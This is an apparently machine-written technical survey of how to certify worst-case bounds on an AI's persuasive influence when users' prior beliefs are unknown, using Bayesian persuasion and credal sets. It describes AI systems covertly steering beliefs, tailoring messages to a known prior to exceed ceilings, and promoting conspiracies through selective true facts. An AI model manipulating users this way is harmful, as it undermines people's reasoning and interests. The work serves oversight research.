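# Sets of priors and worst-case guarantees on how far an AI's messages can move beliefs

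## Certifying an AI's influence when the person's starting beliefs are unknown

An influence bound is a limit on how far an AI system's messages can move a person's beliefs. Certifying one means proving in advance that no message the system might send will break the limit. The sender, here usually the AI, chooses the messages. The receiver is the person who reads them and revises their beliefs in response, and the verifier is the party that must vouch for the bound. The same message moves different people by different amounts, depending on their starting beliefs, which the verifier cannot observe. In robust Bayesian analysis, a branch of statistics, the analyst replaces the single assumed starting belief with a set of candidates and asserts only what holds for every one of them.

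### How a message moves a belief

Bayes' rule is the usual model of how a rational person revises a belief. The prior is the probability that the receiver gives to a proposition before the message, and the posterior is the probability afterwards. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that the proposition is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

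A message's likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the message is if a proposition is true than if it is false. Suppose someone thinks a fund has a 20 percent chance of beating the market, which is odds of 1 to 4. An AI then sends a favourable review with a likelihood ratio of 3. The odds become 3 to 4, a probability of about 43 percent, so the belief shift (posterior minus prior) is about 23 percentage points. A reader who began at 2 percent would end near 6 percent after the same review, a shift of only about 4 points.

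The formula's two factors are the receiver's prior and a likelihood ratio that depends on how the sender behaves, at least when the receiver reads the messages correctly. A verifier may hope to test or constrain the sender's behavior.

### The prosecutor and the judge

In economics, the study of how a sender exploits this rule is called Bayesian persuasion. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the model with the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both initially believe the defendant is guilty with probability 0.3, and the judge convicts if the posterior probability is at least 0.5. The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full outcome. The model represents these choices as a signalling policy, which gives the probability of each message in each state of the world.

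The judge always acquits if there is no investigation, and she convicts 30 percent of the time if an investigation reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best policy doubles that conviction rate. It always produces the message "convict" when the defendant is guilty, and produces it with probability 3/7 when the defendant is innocent. Out of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones receive "convict". A judge who hears this message therefore faces even odds of guilt, and she convicts all 60, although she knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation. The probability 3/7 follows from Bayes' rule. Her prior odds of guilt are 3 to 7, so the message needs a likelihood ratio of 7/3 to bring her to even odds, and any higher rate of false alarms would leave the odds below even.

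Bayes' rule requires the judge's posteriors, weighted by how often each message arrives, to average to her prior. Here, 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this is the only restriction on the prosecutor, who can choose a policy to produce any distribution of posteriors with that average. Limiting the average change in belief therefore doesn't help a verifier, because under the receiver's prior that average is zero whatever the sender does.

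All of this rests on the number 0.3. Keep the investigation fixed and vary only the judge's prior:

| Judge's prior of guilt | Posterior after "convict" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.21 | acquit |
| 0.20 | 0.37 | acquit |
| 0.29 | 0.49 | acquit |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | convict |
| 0.40 | 0.61 | convict |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | convict |

A sender worries that the receiver is more sceptical than assumed, while someone verifying an upper limit on the receiver's belief worries that she is already more convinced than assumed. For example, a prosecutor who designs his policy for a judge with a prior of 0.30 wins no cases if her prior is really 0.29. But if the rule is that the probability she assigns to guilt must never pass 0.5, the same policy just meets the rule when her prior is 0.3 and breaks it when her prior is 0.4.

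*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) also reports experiments in which the receiver's prior strongly affected how well persuasion worked, though the receivers were language models, not people. The courtroom also differs from a chat in that the judge knows the signalling policy, while a chatbot's user ordinarily does not. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025) describes one way around this, in which the persuading model explains its information structure during the dialogue, but an ordinary assistant is not required to do so.

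### What a certificate would consist of

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general architecture for proofs about AI systems. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, and a safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. An algorithm, which the paper calls a verifier, produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

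To certify an AI's influence, the world model has to include a person, represented by a prior and a rule for updating it. One possible specification is a posterior ceiling, which is the maximum probability the receiver may assign to some stated proposition. Dalrymple and colleagues give eight examples, ranging from code translation and self-driving cars to stabilising the climate, but none concerns what people believe. They do mention a chatbot that must never give harmful advice, and they expect that formalising this requirement robustly would need a very detailed world model.

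Their proposal for modelling people is more useful here. They doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest that the world model instead list a set of possible behaviours for each human, and that the verifier check the specification against every combination. They also name the handling of "both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty" as a key challenge. One can attach probabilities to Bayesian uncertainty but not to Knightian uncertainty, which is named after the economist Frank Knight.

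Whether a verifier certifies the AI can depend on whether they average the judge's possible priors or check each one. Suppose the judge's prior is either 0.1 or 0.4, and the ceiling on the posterior is 0.5. A verifier who gives the two priors equal weight gets an average of 0.25, from which the message "convict" leads to a posterior of 0.44, so they certify the AI. A verifier who has no basis for weights must check both priors, and cannot certify the AI because a judge who starts at 0.4 ends at 0.61.

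Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI object that its guarantees apply to a simplified model and not to the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 is right whenever it does. A model of the judge can be loose in the same way. If it places her prior only somewhere between 0.1 and 0.4, then "convict" leaves her belief somewhere between 0.21 and 0.61, and the verifier can certify a ceiling of 0.65 but not one of 0.5. The paper also recommends a runtime monitor that compares the deployed system with the model and switches to a fallback when they diverge. Such a monitor is much less effective for beliefs than for temperatures, because it would have to observe the judge's beliefs, which are hidden.

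### Why the prior stays hidden

A verifier can collect only indirect evidence about a person's prior. *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a belief from what questioning can elicit and from what the person can find by introspection. People asked for a probability will give one even if they have never considered the proposition or have conflicting evidence about it. A question asked just before a conversation with the AI is also a message that may change the belief, and the answer is out of date as soon as the conversation begins.

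The verifier can learn somewhat more from a person's choices, but not enough. A judge who convicts on hearing "convict" shows only that her prior was at least 0.3. Choices depend on values as well as beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains that in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, infinitely many pairs of probability and utility functions fit the same preference ranking. Under that theory, even a complete record of someone's preferences would not determine their probabilities. Leonard Savage's older theory does give a unique probability function, but it needs stronger assumptions.

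### Credal sets and their three readings

A verifier who doesn't know a person's prior can still specify a set that should contain it. A credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a set of probability distributions that the analyst treats as admissible without assigning them weights. Formal definitions, such as the one in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026), add that the set is closed and convex, meaning it includes its own boundary and every weighted average of its members. For a single proposition, the set is an interval of probabilities, such as 0.1 to 0.4. To update the set on a message, the verifier applies Bayes' rule to each member and collects the results. Including the averages doesn't raise the worst-case posterior, because the posterior of an averaged prior is a weighted average of the members' posteriors and so can't exceed the largest of them.

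The arithmetic is the same whatever the set stands for. The meaning of the certificate is not.

In the simplest case, the set can represent a verifier's uncertainty about one person's prior. The person has a definite prior, say 0.37, but the verifier knows only that it lies between 0.1 and 0.4. The certificate is then a claim about that person's single posterior, and better evidence about the person would shrink the set.

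The set can also describe a population. Millions of users hold different priors, each of them definite, and the certificate has to cover them all. More evidence about the population will not shrink this set, because users really do differ. Weights do make sense in this case, since some priors are more common than others, and a verifier with good survey data could certify that the bound holds for 99 percent of users. Requiring it to hold for every prior in the set protects users with unusual priors but loosens the bound for everyone else. If the AI tailors its messages, the verifier has to pair each prior with the policy the AI would use on the person who holds it.

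The person may instead have no definite prior. Someone asked about an obscure proposition may have a belief that no single number captures, in which case the whole interval describes their belief. Levi thought this was the interesting case and insisted on distinguishing it from the case where a precise belief exists but is unknown.

A person's choices can show that they have no precise prior, rather than one the verifier doesn't know. In a problem due to Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". For someone who maximises expected winnings, the first preference requires red to be more probable than blue, and the second requires the reverse. No single distribution fits both preferences, so such a person cannot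 be acting on a precise prior. However, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, some experiments find the pattern less common than its reputation suggests, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein attribute it to rules of thumb that people bring from situations where someone may have rigged the odds.

When a receiver has imprecise beliefs, their actions depend on their decision rule as well as their set of beliefs. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) contrasts a sceptical receiver, who acts only if every causal model consistent with the sender's disclosures supports the action, with a credulous one, who acts if at least one such model does. A message can also widen the range of an imprecise receiver's beliefs when one would expect it to narrow that range, an effect statisticians call dilation.

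### Where the idea came from

The statistician I.J. Good thought most subjective probabilities could be narrowed only to an interval of values. Commentators associate him with a "black box" picture of belief, from a 1962 paper, in which the mind contains a precise probability function that its owner can access only indirectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is unclear whether Good thought this function was real or just a calculating device. Herbert Robbins, also a statistician, did early work on the decision rule now called Gamma-minimax, which selects the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the set of priors.

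Berger's *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis* defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs, which include likelihoods as well as priors. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* goes further and builds a full theory of statistics on imprecise probabilities. Berger's definition suits a verifier who doesn't know a person's precise prior, while Levi and Walley also wanted a theory for people who don't have a precise prior at all.

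### The nearest existing work on AI

No published paper appears to have used a credal set of human priors to derive a bound on an AI's persuasive influence, at least among research preprints up to late summer 2026. Several come close in different ways.

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a human who tries to guess *n* yes-or-no facts correctly and a misaligned AI that wants "yes" guessed as often as possible. A human who would get *R* facts right on average from the prior alone gets at most (*n* + *R*)/2 right under any policy that is optimal for the AI. With ten facts and seven right unaided, the cap is 8.5. The cap exists because the AI can always secure a certain number of "yes" guesses, and each "yes" is wrong when the true answer is "no". When the facts are statistically independent, the human does no better than with the prior alone.

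The theorem holds for every prior, so a verifier can use it without knowing the prior, provided the AI and the human share one. But it limits only how much the AI's information can help the human, not how far any belief moves.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) comes closer to certification. It models the fraction of a person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice, which the AI's messages can raise over time. Oberman shows that an influence bound certified once, at deployment, does not account for this growth. In one worked example, the optimal advisor cultivates reliance in sessions of sixteen rounds but never in sessions of fifteen. A message can build reliance while recommending exactly what the person would have done anyway, so checking how far single messages displace behaviour cannot detect this effect.

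Oberman uses "prior-free" to mean that the approach assumes no probability distribution over reward functions. The person's beliefs about the world are not part of the model. The model also leaves out people who draw their own inferences from the advice, who are the people Bayes' rule describes. The result therefore does not prove anything about belief shifts, but it is a reason for caution when certifying them one conversation at a time.

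A separate literature studies unknown receivers, but from the sender's perspective. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) considers a sender who knows neither the receiver's prior nor how strongly the receiver sticks to it, and *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) cites earlier studies of senders who must learn the prior. *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences* (2026) treats Knightian uncertainty about what the receiver wants. AI research has used credal sets for other purposes, such as modeling an agent's own decisions under uncertainty in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). A verifier who wants a guarantee about people's beliefs has to combine bounds on posteriors from statistics and privacy research with results from economics on what a sender can achieve against an unknown prior.

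## What a bound on influence can mean

A verifier has to choose what to limit before proving that an AI stays within the limit. The limit could apply to the belief a person ends up with, how far that belief moved, or what the person does because of it. A policy that meets one of these limits can badly violate another.

### The candidate quantities

Write *p* for the receiver's prior probability of some proposition and *q* for the posterior after a message. A posterior ceiling requires *q* ≤ *c* for some chosen number *c*. It applies wherever the person started, so someone whose prior is above *c* breaks it even if the AI stays silent. A cap on the belief shift, *q* − *p*, doesn't have this problem, because silence always satisfies it. The odds factor compares odds instead of probabilities:

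odds factor = [*q*/(1 − *q*)] ÷ [*p*/(1 − *p*)]

By Bayes' rule, the odds factor equals the message's likelihood ratio, as long as the receiver reads the message correctly. A verifier can therefore compute the odds factor from the signalling policy alone, but also needs the prior to compute a posterior or a shift.

Multiplying someone's odds by 9 moves their probability from 0.1 to 0.5, but from 0.001 only to about 0.009. A cap of 9 on the odds factor therefore permits a shift of 40 percentage points in one person and less than one point in another. A cap on the shift, in turn, can permit a large change in the odds when the starting probability is low. For example, someone might stop taking a medicine if their probability that it is lethal rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, which is a shift of less than one point but about a hundredfold increase in the odds.

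Many questions have more than two possible answers, and then the verifier may want to compare whole distributions. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any single event. A cap on the total variation between prior and posterior thus caps the shift for every proposition about the state at once. For a single yes-or-no proposition, it is just the size of the shift. Kullback–Leibler divergence instead averages the logarithm of posterior over prior, using the posterior probabilities as weights:

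KL = Σ posterior × ln(posterior ÷ prior)

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* reviews ten such distances and the inequalities that connect them. Pinsker's inequality, restated in *Low Moments, Small Balls and Star Discrepancy* (2026), bounds total variation by √(KL/2). A verifier who shows that the divergence is below 0.02 has therefore shown that no probability moves by more than 0.1. A small total variation does not guarantee a small divergence, however. A move from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 has a divergence of 0.036, while a move from 0.5 to 0.6 is about ten times larger in total variation but has a divergence of only 0.020.

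None of these quantities depends on what the receiver does. Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, consider a receiver who acts if their probability passes a threshold *r*. If *r* lies strictly between *p* and *q*, the message changes the action, and the change is worth |*q* − *r*| by the receiver's own posterior. Otherwise the message is worth nothing. Payoffs here are scaled so that the payoff from acting is one unit higher if the proposition is true than if it is false. With a threshold of 0.5, going from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, while going from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth zero.

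| Change in belief | Shift | Odds factor | KL divergence | New action? | Value to receiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 to 0.009 | 0.008 | 9 | 0.012 | no | 0 |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.40 | 9 | 0.51 | yes | 0 |
| 0.49 to 0.90 | 0.41 | 9.4 | 0.38 | yes | 0.40 |
| 0.51 to 0.90 | 0.39 | 8.6 | 0.35 | no | 0 |

The second row assumes a receiver who, like the judge in the courtroom example, acts at a belief of exactly 0.5. The message changes her decision, but she gains nothing from the change because at even odds she is indifferent between the two verdicts.

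The same formula gives a measure of lost welfare. Suppose the evidence warrants a probability of 0.4 and the AI leaves the person at 0.6. The person acts when they should not and loses 0.1 in welfare. Had the AI left them at a probability of 0.1, they would have lost nothing, even though that is further from the warranted belief. A person who understands the AI's signalling policy never expects to lose by hearing a message, so a loss appears only when someone with better information judges the action.

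Frankel and Kamenica also prove that no metric on beliefs matches the value of information in any decision problem. A metric is a distance that is the same in both directions and that a detour never shortens. Total variation is a metric, so it doesn't match the value of information in any decision problem. A cap on total variation still limits the value of a message when payoffs are bounded. In the threshold example, that value is never more than the size of the shift. Kullback–Leibler divergence and squared distance are not metrics, and each matches the value of information in some decision problem. Squared distance is the value of information to someone who reports a probability and is penalized by the squared error.

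### Average shifts, and whose average

A cap on the average signed shift rules out no policy, because that average is always zero under the receiver's own prior. The average squared shift does vary between policies. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) shows that, for a Bayesian, the average squared shift equals the average fall in uncertainty, where the uncertainty of a probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*). The judge who starts at 0.3 has an uncertainty of 0.21. An investigation that always reveals the truth removes all of it, so her average squared shift is 0.21. The prosecutor's policy gives 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. By this measure, the prosecutor influences the judge less than full disclosure would, even though he exploits her.

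The zero average holds only if messages arrive as often as the receiver expects. Suppose a receiver gives a proposition a probability of 0.2, but propositions of this kind are true 60 percent of the time. An AI sends a signal that is right 80 percent of the time, and the receiver knows this. A favourable signal takes the receiver to 0.5 and an unfavourable one to about 0.06. The receiver expects a favourable signal 32 percent of the time, which makes the average posterior 0.2. Favourable signals really arrive 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56 percent of the time, so the true average is

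0.56 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 0.06 ≈ 0.31

An auditor who tracked many such conversations would find an average rise of 11 points, even though the AI only reported an honest signal. A more accurate AI would produce a larger rise. With a signal that is right 95 percent of the time, the average posterior is 0.49, and with a perfect signal it is 0.6. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove more generally that when two Bayesians disagree about a yes-or-no question, each expects new information to move the other's belief towards their own prior but not past it, and expects better information to move it further. Capping the average shift that an auditor observes would therefore penalise accuracy whenever the public is mistaken.

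With three or more states, the average can also move away from the truth. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, give the example of a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2. The politician's probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, for an expected benefit of 1.1. The bureaucrat's are 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50, for an expected benefit of 1.7. The politician commissions a test that shows only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat's expectation rises to 1.83, because he thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. The politician gives that result a probability of 0.9, so he expects the bureaucrat's estimate to rise to 1.8 on average. If the politician's probabilities are the accurate ones, true reports make an over-optimistic bureaucrat even more over-optimistic on average. The result of Kartik and colleagues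 doesn't apply because the test doesn't distinguish the best case from the worst, which violates their ordering condition.

Disagreement changes how often the parties expect each posterior, but it does not give the sender new ways to persuade. Alonso and Câmara show that one party's posterior determines the other's, whatever the signal was. For a yes-or-no question the conversion is

receiver's posterior odds = sender's posterior odds × (receiver's prior odds ÷ sender's prior odds)

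In the 80 percent signal example, someone with a prior of 0.6 has odds of 6 to 1 after a favourable signal. The receiver's prior odds are one-sixth of that person's, so the same signal brings the receiver to even odds. A bound that holds for every message still holds when priors differ like this, because it doesn't depend on how often each message arrives, but a bound on an average holds only under the frequencies that the verifier assumed.

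### The order of the quantifiers

Privacy researchers who limit what a published output reveals about a secret must also choose whether the limit applies to every output or only on average. In *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022) distinguish guarantees that hold for every output, with probability at least 1 − δ, or on average. They compare two ways of disclosing a secret that has three equally likely values. Both raise an observer's average chance of guessing the secret from 1/3 to 2/3. One leaves the observer two-thirds sure after every output. The other reveals the secret completely in one case out of six, and a verifier who checked only the average would pass it.

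A guarantee that holds with probability 1 − δ is a compromise, but Saeidian and colleagues show that it can fail once someone processes the outputs further. Suppose a program that summarises an AI's messages merges a rare, very persuasive message with a common, mild one. The merged message may still move beliefs past the limit, and it will arrive with probability greater than δ.

The verifier must also say whether the AI settles on its policy before or after it learns the person's prior. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (2016) defines a channel's capacity as its largest leakage over all priors, over all goals an observer might have, or over both. When the capacity is taken over priors, the channel stays fixed while the prior varies. The matching guarantee for an AI concerns one policy:

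for every prior in the set and every message of this policy, *q* ≤ *c*

An AI that adapts to its user needs a stronger guarantee:

for every prior in the set, every policy the AI might adopt on learning that prior, and every message of that policy, *q* ≤ *c*

Suppose the judge's prior is either 0.1 or 0.2, and the ceiling is 0.4. Under the prosecutor's original policy, which has a false-alarm rate of 3/7, hearing "convict" raises the judge's belief to 0.21 or 0.37, so the policy stays under the ceiling. A prosecutor who learns the prior first can cut the false-alarm rate to 1/9 if the prior is 0.1, or to 1/4 if it is 0.2. In either case, hearing "convict" then raises the judge's belief to 0.5, which is above the ceiling.

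Knowing the prior helps a well-meaning designer too. Suppose the designer wants to flag every guilty defendant and tell judges as much as possible without raising their belief in guilt above 0.5. The lowest permissible false-alarm rate is 3/7 for a judge whose prior probability of guilt is 0.3, and 2/3 for a judge whose prior is 0.4. A single policy that is safe for both has to use 2/3, so a flag raises the first judge's belief only to 0.39. The claim that every prior has a safe and informative policy is therefore much weaker than the claim that one informative policy is safe for every prior.

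### The objection from truthful information

A cap on belief change can prevent an AI from telling people things they need to know. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are dangerous together and privately puts the chance at 2 percent. The AI consults a database that flags every dangerous pair and 1 in 200 safe ones. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 200, so an AI that passes it on takes the user to about 80 percent. The objection then has four premises:

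1. The bound caps how far the user's probability may move, whatever the proposition.
2. Some propositions that users think unlikely are true, and the AI sometimes has strong evidence for them.
3. A user who receives strong evidence undiluted, and updates by Bayes' rule, moves further than the cap allows.
4. An AI can satisfy the cap only by withholding the evidence or weakening it.

The cap therefore forbids some important truths. The fourth premise has an unpleasant consequence in this example. With a cap of 20 points, the user's probability can rise no higher than 22 percent, which limits the likelihood ratio to about 14. An AI that still warns about every dangerous pair can then meet the limit only by raising false alarms about 1 in every 14 safe pairs.

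The second premise is hard to deny, and the third follows from Bayes' rule, in which the sender's motive and the truth of the proposition play no part. Experiments on people suggest the same. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), a language model argued for or against conspiracy theories, about nine in ten of which were false. Belief rose by 13.6 points on average when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. Beliefs shifted by 40 points or more in 16 percent of people who heard the case against and 7 percent of those who heard the case for, so a 40-point cap would have blocked more correction than deception.

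The available replies all give up the first premise and limit something other than the raw change in belief.

One possibility is to measure from a truthful baseline, meaning the belief the person would hold after a full and honest account of the evidence. In odds form this has a large advantage, because the prior cancels:

odds after the AI's message ÷ odds after the full evidence = message's likelihood ratio ÷ evidence's likelihood ratio

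An AI that passes on the database flag faithfully scores 1, and one that weakens it to a likelihood ratio of 14 scores about 0.07, whatever the user believed at the start. When the evidence is conclusive, the odds are zero or infinite, so the verifier can't use the ratio and has to compare probabilities instead.

Choosing the baseline is difficult. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) reject the person's initial state as the baseline, because people change without any manipulation and many changes do them good. They discuss proposals to estimate the "natural shifts" a person would undergo without the system. But for a recommender system, "without the system" could mean random recommendations, a chronological feed, a competitor's product or no platform at all.

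A rule that the AI may say only true things is too weak to serve as the baseline. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone who wants to keep you off a plane can tell you about real crashes. When Costello and colleagues told their model to use only accurate arguments, its average effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect against them stayed at 11.0. The researchers attribute the remaining misleading effect to selective use of true facts. The baseline therefore has to be everything relevant that the AI knows, which is harder to specify and check than the accuracy of single statements.

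Another possibility is to measure distance from the truth. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, object to an earlier measure of deception because it counts any belief change, including changes that correct the listener. They propose "belief misalignment", the gap between the listener's beliefs and the facts. In dialogues between language models, this measure tracked human judgments of deception more closely than the four earlier measures they tested.

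Distance from the truth has two weaknesses for certification besides the need to know the truth. First, a limit on every message would forbid honest but fallible reports, because honest evidence is sometimes wrong. The 80 percent signal, for example, moves some receivers from 0.2 to 0.5 on a false proposition. Second, a limit on the average is too lenient. Kartik and colleagues cite a theorem by Francetich and Kreps that a Bayesian's expected posterior for an event, given that the event is true, is higher than her prior. So a receiver who reads messages correctly gets closer to the truth on average under any informative policy, including the prosecutor's. When the defendant is innocent, the judge's average probability of guilt falls from 0.3 to 0.21, even though she wrongly convicts three innocent defendants in seven. The measure can therefore expose an AI that worsens a listener's beliefs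 on average only if the listener misreads its messages. The listener that Abdulhai and colleagues model can misread them, because it assumes that whatever the speaker states is very probably true.

A verifier can instead restrict the bound to chosen propositions. If the verifier knows that a proposition is false, a ceiling on its probability forbids no truths, so the objection fails at its second premise. For open questions the objection still applies in full, and a truthful baseline is the better choice if the verifier can specify one. Someone also has to choose the propositions. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar proposal, which marks parts of a person's mental state as "delicate" and removes the AI's incentive to change them, but they doubt that anyone can cleanly separate those parts from the rest. Because beliefs are connected, a ceiling on listed propositions can also leave related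 ones unprotected. Costello and colleagues found that arguing for one conspiracy theory raised belief in others that the conversation had not discussed.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

Regulators and philosophers more often ask whether influence is manipulative than how large it is. Carroll and colleagues sort definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive if changing people's beliefs or behaviour increases its reward in training. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Covertness is how unaware people are of the way the system is trying to change them. Harm, on one account they discuss, means the person would have been better off without the system's action. Other accounts use different criteria; *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), for example,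 lists intention, incentive and perceived deniability.

These criteria don't include the size of the belief change. The prosecutor has an incentive and an intent to sway the judge, and he doubles the conviction rate. But she knows exactly how he designed the investigation, and Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably a prerequisite for manipulation. On their account he may be persuading her rather than manipulating her, even though he would exceed many caps on influence. An AI that covertly steers millions of people by one percentage point each, against their interests, meets all four criteria but stays within almost any cap on the individual shift. Carroll and colleagues also discuss a stricter position that treats all intentional influence as manipulative. They object that a tutoring system whose purpose is to change what students believe about mathematics would then count as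 manipulative.

Lost welfare is closer to the legal standard than the other quantities a verifier might limit. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The paper separates this outcome harm from process harm, which occurs whenever a system tries to bypass someone's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. A bound on how far beliefs move applies only to outcomes.

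The evidence so far suggests that a verifier could not limit outcomes by screening the AI's text for manipulative tactics, even though text is much easier to observe than belief. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict how much people changed their beliefs or behaviour. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) measured belief shifts in 1,035 people who asked a chatbot for everyday advice, and found no correlation between the manipulative strategies that automated detectors identified and the size of the shift. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers still disagree about where rational persuasion ends and manipulation begins, so even a reliable detector would need a contested definition.

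## Classes of priors and the posterior ranges they give

To certify a posterior ceiling, a verifier must find the highest posterior that any admissible prior can produce. Statisticians have solved this problem for several kinds of credal set, which they call classes of priors. Their work was not about AI, but their formulas apply to any receiver who knows the AI's signalling policy and updates by Bayes' rule.

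The formulas share one starting point. Give each state of the world a weight, equal to its prior probability multiplied by the likelihood of the message, meaning the probability that the AI sends it in that state. Then

posterior = weight of states where the proposition is true ÷ weight of all states

The worst prior puts as much weight as possible on the states where the claim is true and as little as possible on those where it is false. A verifier can compute these two extremes separately and combine them into an upper bound on the posterior. Wasserman and Kadane gave a general bound of this kind in 1990, and *A Novel Bayes' Theorem for Upper Probabilities* (2023) extends it to uncertain likelihoods. The bound is never too low, and it is exact if a single prior in the class reaches both extremes.

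### Intervals on one probability

The simplest class contains every prior that gives a proposition a probability between *a* and *b*. A higher prior always leads to a higher posterior, so the verifier only has to update the two ends:

lowest posterior odds = likelihood ratio × *a*/(1 − *a*)

highest posterior odds = likelihood ratio × *b*/(1 − *b*)

In *Bayesian Robustness*, Ruggeri gives the example of a medical test that detects 95 percent of cases of a disease and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of healthy patients. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, so a physician with a prior of 1 percent reaches a posterior of 8.75 percent. If the verifier knows only that the physician's prior lies between 0.5 and 2 percent, the posterior lies between 4.6 and 16.2 percent. The interval widens from 1.5 percentage points to nearly 12, but the odds at its upper end are still about four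 times those at its lower end.

This calculation assumes that the message is equally likely in every state where the proposition is true, and likewise in every state where it is false. Suppose instead that the test detects every severe case but only 60 percent of mild ones. An interval for the probability that the patient is ill doesn't specify how the physician divides that probability between mild and severe illness. The verifier has to allow for a physician who thinks any illness would be severe and for one who thinks it would be mild, which widens the posterior range to between 2.9 and 17 percent.

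### The contamination class

A verifier may have a reasonable guess at the receiver's whole prior without trusting it completely. The contamination class contains every prior of the form

(1 − η) × base prior + η × any other distribution

where η is the share of the receiver's probability that the guess may have misplaced. Berger and Berliner (1986), in *Robust Bayes and Empirical Bayes Analysis with ε-Contaminated Priors*, describe η as the amount of error in the base prior that the analyst deems possible. In economics, Kosterina has used the same class for a sender who does not know the receiver's prior.

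To find the highest posterior, start with the base prior alone. Let *M* be the overall probability that it gives to the message, and *P* the posterior that it gives to the proposition. After scaling by 1 − η, the total weight is (1 − η)*M*, of which (1 − η)*MP* lies on true states. The stray probability η then adds weight wherever the receiver places it. On a false state it increases only the denominator, which lowers the posterior. On a true state it adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which brings the fraction closer to 1, and it adds more where the message is more likely. The worst prior therefore puts all of η on the true state that makes the message most likely. If *H* is the likelihood in that state,

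highest posterior = [(1 − η)*MP* + η*H*] ÷ [(1 − η)*M* + η*H*]

For the lowest posterior, the stray probability goes to the false state that makes the message most likely. If *G* is the likelihood there,

lowest posterior = (1 − η)*MP* ÷ [(1 − η)*M* + η*G*]

*Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures and the Relationship to Prior-Data Conflict* (2015) credits these formulas to the statistician Peter Huber, who published them in 1973.

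Take a yes-or-no proposition with a base prior of 0.2 and η = 0.1. The receiver's prior can then be anything from 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 to 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.28. The AI sends a message with probability 0.8 if the proposition is true and 0.2 if it is false. The base prior gives *M* = 0.32 and *P* = 0.5, so

highest posterior = (0.144 + 0.08) ÷ (0.288 + 0.08) ≈ 0.61

lowest posterior = 0.144 ÷ (0.288 + 0.02) ≈ 0.47

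With only two states, the contamination class is an interval on one probability, and updating its endpoints, 0.18 and 0.28, directly gives the same answers. The update widens the range from 10 points to 14, and the verifier could certify a ceiling of 0.65 on the posterior.

The class behaves very differently when there are many states and the message is specific. Suppose an engineer asks an AI why a pump failed. The base prior covers the usual mechanical causes and gives no probability to a software fault. The AI's message would be certain if software were the cause, and would have a probability of only 0.001 under any other cause. Let η be 0.01, a tenth of its value in the previous example. The base prior gives *M* = 0.001 and *P* = 0, so

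highest posterior = 0.01 ÷ (0.00099 + 0.01) ≈ 0.91

The lowest posterior probability of a software fault is zero, and it belongs to an engineer whose prior matches the base prior exactly, whose probability will never rise above zero. An engineer who starts by giving a fault a 1 percent chance ends up 91 percent sure of it.

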